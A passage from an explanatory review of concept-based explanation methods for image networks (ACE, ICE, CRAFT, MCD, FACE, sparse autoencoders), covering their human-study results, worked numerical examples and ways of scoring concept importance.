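To test meaningfulness, 30 participants were shown four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the set they found more meaningful. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. However, four similar segments stand out next to random ones whether or not they mean anything, so this result may largely repeat the first one.

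The participants also described their chosen set in one word, which tests meaning more directly. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym (a figure caption gives 55%). The two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers. People therefore agreed more on the general subject of a cluster than on exactly what it represented. This matters to anyone acting on the explanation, because "person" and "face" suggest different faults.

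### Whether the network needs the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested how important the concepts were to the network's predictions, which the human tests did not involve. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs from the same 100 classes, segmented them, and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then removed or added concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Adding only the top five recovered roughly 80% of the original accuracy. These results support the ranking, although a photograph with pieces missing is an unusual input.

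They also tested whether the network could recognize a class from these pieces without their normal arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these stitched images correctly for 20 classes, including zebras and liners, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Chance accuracy with 1,000 classes is 0.1%, not 0.001% as the paper prints, so these results are still far above chance.

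For many classes, then, the network did not need the parts to be in the right places. This fits other research from the same period, which found that image networks relied heavily on texture and small local features. The stitched images are weaker evidence for the ranking, because Ghorbani and colleagues report no comparison with images stitched from low-ranked concepts, which the network might also have classified correctly. Some stitched images may also have shown a complete animal on a plain background, since the coarsest segments can contain whole objects.

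The most discussed finding is that the most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. Stitched images of jerseys were also enough for the network to classify them as "basketball". A jersey is legitimate evidence that a photograph shows a basketball game, but the class is named after the ball, and a network that relies on jerseys could fail to recognize a ball lying in a driveway. The researchers did not report a test on basketballs without jerseys or on jerseys from other sports, so the finding does not show how often the network would miss a ball on its own.

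Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, applied a method that does not segment images to a different network, VGG16. They also found shirts among its basketball concepts, along with heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. ACE's jersey cluster is therefore unlikely to be a result of how SLIC segmented the images. But both networks were trained on ImageNet, so the agreement may reflect how often its basketball photographs contain jerseys.

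Less surprisingly, the lettering mattered for police vans but the asphalt did not, and the lights mattered more than the seats for carousels.

### Coherent clusters that miss the point

Nobody knows every concept that a network uses on ordinary photographs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore made artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the correct answers. They used each of several methods to find five concepts, then showed people the ten image pieces that best matched each concept and asked them to name the shape the pieces had in common. Each of the 20 participants judged two methods, so eight people judged each method.

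When ACE used segments, people agreed on the shape shown by 4.75 of its five concepts, but the concepts covered only 2.75 of the five relevant shapes. The other clusters showed irrelevant shapes or repeated a relevant one. With square patches instead of segments, the figures were 4.625 and 3.0, so the way of cutting up the images made little difference here. K-means without the rest of ACE also scored 4.75 for agreement and covered 3.75 of the relevant shapes. Yeh and colleagues' own method, which looks for concepts from which the network's answers can be recovered, scored 5 on both measures.

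These images are much simpler than photographs, and the researchers were comparing ACE with their own method. Still, the result shows that people can agree on what a cluster depicts even when the cluster doesn't affect the network's answer. A high score on the intruder task is therefore not evidence that the network uses a concept.

The similarity measure also complicates the human tests. ACE relies on earlier research which found that distances in the late layers of ImageNet-trained networks match people's sense of visual similarity well. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the network under study also supplied the distances. This helps to group segments that the network represents in similar ways. But people's success in recognising the clusters then partly repeats the earlier finding about this kind of network, and may not carry over to networks trained on other images.

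Sauter and colleagues give some evidence that it does not always hold. They trained five networks on microscope images of skin cancer and planted biases, for example by halving the chance of drawing tumour tissue for the training set. They concluded that ACE made the biases visible, but they judged this by inspecting the concepts and charts of TCAV scores, and they already knew what the biases were. In some settings, they found the concepts less intuitive than those reported for everyday photographs.

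Ghorbani and colleagues mention that a cluster may look incoherent either because the method has failed or because the network treats things as similar that people consider different. They report that no incoherent concept appeared among the top five for any of their 100 classes. An incoherent cluster that reflects how the network groups things would be a real finding, but ACE offers no way to tell it from a failure of the method.

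The grey padding may also affect the results, because the network was trained on complete photographs and may respond differently to an enlarged segment on a grey background than to the same segment in its natural surroundings. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise these inputs as artificial, and add that resizing can distort proportions and always discards the original scale. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the fill colour can introduce bias. When Vielhaben and colleagues looked for ACE's police van concepts in new photographs, they found them in only a fraction of the images. The concepts were hard to make out there, although they had looked much more coherent in the training photographs. Vielhaben and colleagues suspect that ACE's concepts generalise poorly, but they based this on looking at the examples.

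ACE can also return what people would consider the same concept more than once. For one class, it listed wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces separately, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should be merged. Asking for a fixed number of clusters makes such splits more likely in classes with few distinct parts. The researchers suggest tuning the settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

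A more basic limit is that ACE can only find concepts that occupy a patch of pixels. It can find a hoop and a ball, but it cannot represent that the ball is above the hoop. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more complex and abstract concepts may be hard to extract automatically. They tested ACE only on images, where grouping the input into meaningful units is relatively easy.

### Better segments

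Grobrügge and colleagues tried to solve the problems of ragged segments and grey padding together. Their method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts in almost any picture. It uses SAM's finest division of 400 training photographs per class and ignores regions smaller than 1% of the image. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of regions per photograph instead of fixing it at 25. For the ten classes studied, the number of clusters ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans.

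HU-MCD also replaces the padding. It passes the photograph through the network together with a mask that marks the chosen region, and at each layer it drops activations that depend only on the area outside it. At the first layer, however, the network still receives a narrow band of pixels around the region, because otherwise the outline of a small object such as a tyre could disappear.

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compares this masking with two kinds of grey filling, one that leaves the segment at its original size and one that crops and enlarges it as ACE does. Both fillings did worse than masking when the researchers deleted and inserted concepts in order of importance. The researchers were surprised that the two fillings did about equally badly, because a small segment left at its original size is surrounded by far more grey. They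 infer that enlarging the segment reduces the grey but also does harm by distorting scale and proportions.

In a study with 41 participants, each question showed a new photograph with one region highlighted and five groups of example segments from the same class. The participant had to choose the group that the region belonged to. Each participant answered five questions per method, which gave 205 answers for each method. The comparison included ACE and MCD, an earlier method that works on activations without segmenting the image.

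| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the correct group | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Concepts rated recognisable and given a distinct description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |

ACE scored 43% in the later study, compared with 99% in the original intruder task, partly because the later task was harder. Spotting one odd image among six is easier than deciding which of five groups from a single class a new region belongs to, especially if two of the groups are near-duplicates. The new photographs may also have lowered the score, given what Vielhaben and colleagues saw. Random choice would give 20%, so ACE's concepts did convey something. But the later task is closer to how an analyst would use the concepts, and its result is much less favorable to them.

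SAM learned to segment images from outlines that people had approved, which Grobrügge and colleagues give as one reason its regions are easy to interpret. The improvement therefore comes from outside the network under study. Vielhaben and colleagues objected that ACE's segments need not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit, and this applies to SAM's regions as well. *ConceptScope* (2025) adds that HU-MCD has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. It tends to find "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but does not distinguish commercial from military aircraft. ACE, by contrast, could pick up textures from SLIC's finest segments. HU-MCD did, however, find human hands among the concepts for tailed frogs, a cue that an analyst would want to investigate.

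### Bringing a person back in

Automatic clustering may group segments that are close together in activation space but do not form a concept anyone would recognise. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore have a person do the grouping, but keep the labelling short. Their system, ConceptExtract, cuts the images into patches, records the activations, and arranges the patches on a screen so that similar ones are close together. A user who notices several shadows, for example, marks a few patches as shadows and a few others as not.

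The system then trains a small network on the activations of these patches. For every other patch, this network gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the patch shows a shadow. The user corrects some of the results, and the system trains the small network again. This is a form of active learning, in which the program directs the person to the examples whose labels would help most. Zhao and colleagues found it especially useful to correct the small network's confident errors.

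The user can put the finished concept into TCAV or compare the main network's accuracy with and without it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that makes a mistake about a dog in the shadow of a tree. With a "shadow" concept, its developers can check whether shadows cause errors throughout the dataset or whether this mistake was a coincidence.

ConceptExtract, like TCAV, relies on a person to choose the concept. The user has more help than someone starting from scratch, because the screen shows what the images contain and can mark the patches on which the main network makes mistakes. Users may still miss a cue that looks unremarkable, as happened at first with the borders of the aeroplane pictures.

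## Splitting activations into concept directions

ACE puts every image segment into exactly one cluster. A segment that shows a dog's ear against grass has to count as either "ear" or "grass", although the network's activations probably reflect both. Later methods replaced clustering with factorisation, which describes an activation vector as a weighted sum of several concept directions. The same segment can then have weights for both concepts, such as 2 for "ear" and 1 for "grass".

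### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

Factorisation has two halves. An encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a list of strengths $u_1, \dots, u_k$, one for each concept. A decoder multiplies each concept's direction $v_j$ by its strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j v_j$$

Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) call the encoder and decoder together a concept autoencoder. An autoencoder is a program that recodes its input and then rebuilds it.

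Take a layer with three units and a dictionary of two directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). With strengths 2 and 1, the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). The encoder's task is harder because most activations can't be reproduced exactly. For the activation (2, 1, 4), no pair of strengths fits all three units. Strengths of 2⅓ and 1⅓ minimize the squared error and give roughly (2.33, 1.33, 3.67).

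K-means also fits this description, but its decoder can only return one of the cluster centres. If the two directions were centres, the nearest one to (2, 1, 3) would be (1, 0, 1), with a squared error of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, whereas the weighted sum has no error.

### One problem, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main ways of discovering concepts solve the same problem. They stack the activations of many images into a matrix $A$, with one row per image. $U$ holds the strengths, also with one row per image, and $V$ holds the directions as columns. Every method then looks for the $U$ and $V$ that minimise the total squared error,

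$$\lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

and the methods differ in which $U$ and $V$ they allow.

| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One concept per activation, always at the same strength |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | $V^\top V = I$ | Directions at right angles, strengths of either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | $U \ge 0$, $V \ge 0$ | Concepts add up and never cancel |
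| Sparse autoencoder | $U = \psi(A)$, $\lVert U \rVert_0 \le K$ | A small network $\psi$ computes the strengths, and few of them are non-zero |

For a given number of directions, PCA reconstructs activations with the smallest possible error, but its directions can be hard to interpret. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it may miss the dog's head in a class of dog pictures if every picture shows one. Its directions are also at right angles to each other, which the directions for a dog's parts need not be. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, but PCA's reconstructions can contain negative values that these networks could never produce.

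NMF uses no negative numbers, so it tends to find parts that add up to the whole. With PCA, which allows subtraction, a close-up of a dog's head might come out as "whole dog" minus "legs".

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the second-to-last layer of several networks. The results for ResNet50, a common image classifier, were as follows.

| Measure | PCA | NMF | K-means |
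|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, relative to the activations | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of strengths that are zero | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The paper's text defines the second measure as the share of non-zero strengths, but the values only make sense as the share of zeros, since K-means uses a single concept at a time. NMF comes second in all three rows, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. All three methods have large errors. Even PCA's error is about half the size of the activations, so all three sets of concepts miss a considerable part of the layer's output.

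### Factorising without segments

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) proposed the first widely used factorisation method, Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They intended it to fix a problem with ACE, which can't turn its clusters back into a prediction, so an analyst can't measure how much information the explanation has lost.

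ICE does not cut up the image. The output of a convolutional layer is already a grid of positions, with one vector of channel activations at each position. ICE collects these vectors from all positions in all training images of a class, stacks them into a matrix $V$ (here the activations, not the directions), and splits it:

$$V = SP + U, \qquad \min_{S \ge 0,\, P \ge 0} \lVert V - SP \rVert_F$$

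$P$ holds the concept directions, $S$ holds the strength of every concept at every position, and $U$ holds the remainder. Because $S$ records strengths by position, it also shows where in the image a concept appears. To illustrate a concept, ICE shows the images in which it is strongest and highlights the areas where its strength is above a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues worked at the last convolutional layer. After this layer, many networks only average over the positions and apply one set of weights per class, so the class score splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. If the weights for "dog" are (1, 0, 2), the direction (1, 0, 1) adds 1 + 2 = 3 points per unit of strength, and (0, 1, 1) adds 2. With strengths 2 and 1, the concepts contribute 6 and 2 points, which sum to 8, the score of the activation (2, 1, 3). ICE can therefore explain single photographs, which ACE could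 not, as well as whole classes.

To measure what the explanation loses, the researchers fed rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and compared its predictions with the original ones. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best and clustering did worst. NMF came close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, using activations rebuilt by PCA or NMF reduced the network's accuracy by 2 to 5%. The test was somewhat lenient because each image had only five candidate classes.

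They then tested whether people could understand the concepts. The 157 participants did the kind of matching task that Grobrügge and colleagues later used. It also had five groups to choose from, so a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
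| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, say the study showed that NMF is more interpretable than both alternatives, but Zhang and colleagues concluded only that it is at least as interpretable as clustering. The study clustered feature-map positions with K-means, so it did not test ACE's image segments.

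The participants' confidence again poorly predicted their accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet50, people who saw PCA concepts and people who saw NMF concepts were both 78% confident on average, although the NMF group was right about twice as often.

### Crops, sub-concepts and concept heatmaps

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) kept NMF but changed its input. They criticised ICE for finding concepts tied to a position, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom would be two concepts. This is hard to reconcile with ICE's equations, in which vectors from all positions share one dictionary. The network may represent grass differently at the two positions, but the factorisation doesn't separate them.

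CRAFT takes random rectangular crops of the photographs, enlarges them to the network's input size, averages each crop's activations over all positions, and factorises the averages with NMF. Many networks are trained on randomly cropped images, so a crop is a more natural input than a segment surrounded by grey. A crop often contains several things, but NMF can describe it as a mixture of concepts.

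CRAFT also selects photographs differently, using those that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. If a network wrongly classifies some pictures as "shovel", the features behind these mistakes can appear among its shovel concepts.

The second change is that CRAFT can split a concept using an earlier layer. A classifier has to bring all images of a class together by its last layer, and this can blend distinct concepts into one. When a concept looks mixed, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. An analyst can repeat this step.

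Fel and colleagues tested the splitting of concepts into sub-concepts on 36 machine learning experts and 37 laypeople, who were asked to find the odd one out among five image crops. Laypeople were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts, a barely significant difference. Experts were right 70% of the time for the concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts, which could be due to chance. In another task, about three quarters of the answers matched a crop with its sub-concept instead of the broader parent. This is weak evidence that the sub-concepts are more meaningful, because a crop will usually resemble a narrow group that contains it more than a wide one.

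CRAFT's third addition is a heatmap for each concept. Gradient heatmaps depend on how much a small change in the activations changes a concept's strength, but NMF finds the strengths by searching for the smallest error, and they have no simple formula. Fel and colleagues used the implicit function theorem, which gives these derivatives from the conditions that hold at the minimum. In the three-unit example, raising the third unit from 3 to 4 raised both strengths by a third, so the derivative of each with respect to that unit is ⅓. CRAFT backpropagates these derivatives to the pixels.

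CRAFT's main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet50 labelled "shovel". The two most important concepts, each shown with its own heatmap, look like dirt and ski trousers, which are both common in pictures of people shovelling. These names are the researchers' interpretation of the image crops, but they suggest an understandable reason for the mistake.

CRAFT helped people predict a network's answers on new pictures in two of three tasks. In the best case, telling huskies from wolves, people using CRAFT were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. With two species of fox, people using CRAFT did slightly worse than those without explanations.

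### Concepts with more than one direction

The methods so far treat each concept as a single direction, but a network may represent one concept along several directions at once. Wheels, for example, vary in size, spokes and viewing angle, and the network may use several directions to represent this variety. A method limited to single directions would have to list them as separate concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several basis directions. One direction spans a line through the origin and two span a plane, while MCD's concepts typically have dozens of basis directions.

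To find the subspaces, MCD first writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of as few other activation vectors as possible. The vectors in the sum tend to come from the same subspace as the original, because a few vectors from that subspace are enough to reconstruct it. MCD then builds a graph that links each vector to those in its sum, and divides the graph by spectral clustering, which SpRAy also uses on heatmaps. Unlike K-means, this can group two vectors that are far apart if they lie in the same subspace. Applying PCA within each group then gives the basis directions.

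Unlike ACE, MCD keeps whatever the concepts don't cover and reports it as a remainder. Each activation is then exactly the sum of its concept parts and the remainder. If only averaging and a linear step follow, the class score is also a sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder, plus a constant.

Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness by how much of a class's weight vector the concepts cover, and they counted how many concepts it took to cover half. For ten ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet50, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average and PCA needed 146.7. The researchers describe this as a thirtyfold difference in conciseness. However, MCD's concepts had 44.2 dimensions on average, or about 212 directions in total, which is more than PCA used. MCD groups its directions into fewer concepts, and whether this makes the explanation simpler depends on whether people can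 tell what a multidimensional concept means. The comparison also used the PCA form of ICE, which people had found hardest to read, instead of the NMF form that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

In a later test of readability by Grobrügge and colleagues, people matched regions to MCD's concepts even less reliably than to ACE's. Vielhaben and colleagues had anticipated that the concepts might confuse non-experts. They deliberately left out anything that would push the concepts towards human categories, because it could make a network look more understandable than it is.

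### Keeping the predictions unchanged

ICE and CRAFT choose the directions that best reconstruct the activations, regardless of how reconstruction errors affect the rest of the network. Suppose a class score depends only on the third unit, with a weight of 10. An error of 0.1 in that unit changes the score by 1. An error of 1 in the first unit doesn't change the score, but its squared error is 100 times larger.

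Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for changes in the prediction:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A) \,\Vert\, h(UW^\top)\big)$$

$W$ is the dictionary and $h$ is the rest of the network, including the step that turns class scores into probabilities. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. If the network gives "rabbit" 90% and "hare" 10%, and the rebuilt activation changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The loss of confidence adds to the penalty even though the top answer is still "rabbit". The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

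Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class. In one test, they used only images that the network had classified correctly and fed the rebuilt activations back into the network. With CRAFT's concepts, the network classified 40% of the trains correctly, while with FACE's it still classified every image in every class correctly. The average errors for the ten ImageNet classes were as follows.

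| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, ResNet-34 | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Change in prediction (KL), ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Reconstruction error, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| Change in prediction (KL), MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |

ICE reconstructed the activations best but preserved the predictions worst, which supports the argument for the penalty. FACE's advantage over CRAFT was small for ResNet-34 and large for MobileNetV2. FACE unsurprisingly has the lowest divergence, since it is the only one of the three methods that minimises it.

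FACE's lower reconstruction error on MobileNetV2 is more puzzling. CRAFT minimises only that error, so it could not have done worse if both methods had solved their problems equally well on the same data. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from a better fitting procedure. The penalty also seems to contribute, because FACE's scores improved when the researchers raised $\lambda$ from near zero to a small value. On ImageNet, raising it beyond about 1,000 made the scores fall sharply.

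Bhusal and colleagues also removed concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. The network's accuracy fell faster with their method than with the others. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, their method scored 0.891, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja consider such scores unreliable because setting a concept's strength to zero can produce an activation unlike any the network normally has, and may not remove the concept cleanly.

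The penalty can change the explanation a person sees. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's top concept showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed other facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. They may be right, since faces reveal age, but they don't report testing this by changing the hair or the face in the photographs. They also did not ask people to interpret FACE's concepts, and they designed the method only for convolutional networks.

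### From one class to a whole model

ICE, CRAFT and FACE make a new dictionary for every class. At 25 concepts per class, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have 25,000 directions in a ResNet50 layer that has 2,048 units. Many would be near-copies, such as grass for cows and grass for sheep, and these methods don't link them. Large language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time, don't have a short list of classes to make dictionaries for.

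A sparse autoencoder learns one large dictionary for all inputs. It is a small network with a single hidden layer, trained on activations recorded from the model under study. In a common design, its two halves are

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = V u + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_e$, $b_e$, $V$ and $b_d$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and the columns of $V$ are the concept directions. Training reduces

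$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j,$$

with the directions held to a fixed length so that the strengths cannot shrink without cost. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges for every bit of strength, which drives most strengths to zero. Other designs drop the second term and simply keep the $K$ largest strengths, which is the limit in Fel and colleagues' formulation.

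The sparsity penalty is necessary because the dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has units. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each unit its own direction, which would reveal nothing beyond the units themselves. A dictionary trained with the penalty may hold tens of thousands of directions, with only a few dozen active for any one input.

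Researchers expect so many directions because of a hypothesis called superposition. A layer with 2,000 units can have at most 2,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts occur at the same time, a network can use these directions to represent many more concepts than it has units, with little interference between them. Each unit would then help represent many unrelated concepts, which would explain why individual units are often hard to interpret.

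Sparse autoencoders have two practical advantages over NMF at this scale. Their encoder finds the strengths for each activation in one quick calculation, while NMF has to search for the best strengths each time. They also accept negative activations, which are common in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a language model, every word fragment supplies an activation vector, so ordinary text yields as much training data as researchers can process. Researchers interpret a direction by collecting the passages in which it is strongest. They can also raise or lower its strength as the model writes and see how the text changes.

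In 2025, Kumar and Ahuja described sparse autoencoders as a promising and scalable method for large language models, and noted that researchers had recently begun to apply them to vision models. A person can look through the 25 concepts of one class in a few minutes, but not through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 20,000 directions.

### Choosing the number of concepts

Each of these methods needs a number of concepts or a rule for choosing it. With too few directions, distinct concepts share one, and with too many, a single concept is split across several. Reconstruction error can't determine the right number, because the lowest achievable error never rises as directions are added and reaches zero when there are as many directions as units.

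Kumar and Ahuja observe that earlier work set the number of concepts arbitrarily and used the same number for every class. Bhusal and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 concepts for FACE. On ImageNet and COCO, another collection of photographs, the scores for removing and adding concepts improved steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, which gives some support to the usual choice of 25. Zhang and colleagues used 10 concepts per class in their human study and showed participants the top five, but their figure of a 2 to 5% loss in accuracy was for 30 or more. The study therefore doesn't show that people could read the more faithful explanations.

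The same number of concepts can also cover more of one network than of another. Vielhaben and colleagues set MCD to five concepts for two versions of ResNet50 that differed only in their training. The concepts covered 89% of the class weights in one version and 49% in the other. Even 30 concepts in the second version covered less than three did in the first. MCD addresses this by fixing the coverage and letting the number of concepts vary, but someone still has to choose the coverage.

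Changing the number of concepts in NMF changes every concept, because NMF fits them all together. An analyst who asks for 15 concepts instead of 10 may not find the original 10 among them. In PCA, adding an eleventh direction leaves the first ten unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can learn a single direction for a combination of concepts. Suppose that (1, 0, 1) stands for "red" and (0, 1, 1) for "car", and that their combination (2, 1, 3) is a common activation. A third direction in the dictionary can then align with (2, 1, 3). With all directions scaled to length one, this reduces the total strength needed to reconstruct the activation from about 4.24 to 3.74, and the error is zero either way. Training therefore favours a separate "red car" direction, even if the network computes "red" and "car" separately.

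### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

A direction can be necessary for rebuilding the activations and still have no influence on the network's answer. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernard dogs. The network may well represent the grass, so a good dictionary has to include it, but the network might recognise the dog just as easily without it. Reconstruction error measures how much of the layer's content the dictionary captures, including content the network may not use. Kůr and colleagues prove that, for a fixed network, a small enough error guarantees nearly the same predictions, but this guarantee applies to the dictionary as a whole, not to any one direction.

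Different dictionaries can also rebuild the same activations equally well. Suppose a layer only ever produces the activations (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2). The directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) rebuild all three exactly, with strengths (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). So do the directions (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), which are the first two activations themselves. The remaining activation is one third of their sum. All the strengths and direction entries are non-negative in both cases, so NMF could return either dictionary. FACE's penalty would not help choose between them, because it is zero for both.

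Bhusal and colleagues cite a general result that meaningful hidden factors cannot be learned without labels unless one makes assumptions about them. They regard agreement with the network's predictions as such an assumption, but in this example it does not settle the choice. A preference for sparsity would settle it in favour of (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), which need fewer non-zero strengths. But that preference comes from the researchers, and the network may not be organised that way.

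## Ranking concepts by importance and testing the ranking

A dictionary of concepts describes what a layer's activations contain, but the network may use only some of these concepts to classify an image. Concept-based methods therefore give each concept an importance score in a second step. ACE uses the TCAV score for this. Fel and colleagues showed that heatmap methods can also score concepts. A heatmap method scores each pixel by its effect on the output, and its formula works just as well with the concepts' strengths in place of the pixel values.

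### Scoring the concepts in one prediction

The activation (2, 1, 3) consists of 2 units of the first concept's direction, (1, 0, 1), and 1 unit of the second's, (0, 1, 1). Suppose the network's last step multiplies the activation's three values by the weights 3, −1 and 0 and adds up the results, which gives an output of 5. Each unit of the first concept adds 3 to the output and each unit of the second subtracts 1, so the first concept contributes 6 and the second contributes −1.

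Occlusion finds these contributions by setting one strength at a time to zero and measuring how far the output falls. Removing the first concept lowers the output from 5 to −1, so its contribution is 6. Removing the second raises the output from 5 to 6, so its contribution is −1. Gradient times input multiplies each strength by the slope, which is the change in the output per unit of strength. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first concept and 1 × (−1) = −1 for the second. The two methods agree whenever the output is a weighted sum of the strengths plus a constant.

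Some other scores are less useful for such outputs, because a concept's slope is the same for every image. A concept's TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the slope is positive, so here it can only be 0 or 1. VarGrad measures how much the slope varies when the strengths change slightly at random, so it gives every concept a score of zero.

The methods disagree when the output is not a weighted sum. Suppose the output is the activation of the third unit, capped at 2. A ReLU network can easily compute such a cap. Both concepts contribute to the third unit's activation of 3, so the output is 2.

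| Method | First concept | Second concept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Insertion starts with all strengths at zero and adds one concept. Occlusion scores the second concept zero because the first is enough to reach the cap. Gradient times input scores both concepts zero because a tiny change in either strength leaves the output at 2. An analyst who saw only the gradient times input scores would conclude that neither concept mattered, although the output would be zero without both concepts.

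If two concepts have strengths 2 and 1, and the output is the sum of their strengths capped at 2, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give them different scores. Integrated gradients multiplies each concept's strength by the average slope of the output as both strengths grow proportionally from zero to their actual values. The slope is 1 for the first two thirds of the way and 0 after that, so the scores are 2 × ⅔ and 1 × ⅔. The Shapley value averages what a concept adds to the output over every order in which the concepts could be added. The stronger concept adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 1.5 and the weaker concept's is 0.5. Both methods' scores add up to 2, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

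CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which Bhusal and colleagues also adopted for FACE. The computer repeatedly multiplies each strength by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the output $y$ varies. If $m_{-i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts, the index of concept $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid m_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the numbers for the other concepts stay fixed. It includes effects that the concept has only in combination with others. For the uncapped output, $y = 6m_1 - m_2$, the two variances are in the ratio 36 to 1, so the indices are 36/37 ≈ 0.97 and 1/37 ≈ 0.03. The first concept therefore looks 36 times as important as the second, although its contribution is only six times as large. The index also does not show that the second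 concept lowers the output.

### Checking a ranking by removing concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of heatmaps to concepts. The deletion test sets the concepts' strengths to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. The insertion test starts with all strengths at zero and adds the concepts back. The third test removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in the class score with the summed importance of each set. Published deletion scores are not always comparable, because Fel and colleagues report the area under the curve of class scores, where lower is better, while Bhusal and colleagues report the area over it, where higher is better.

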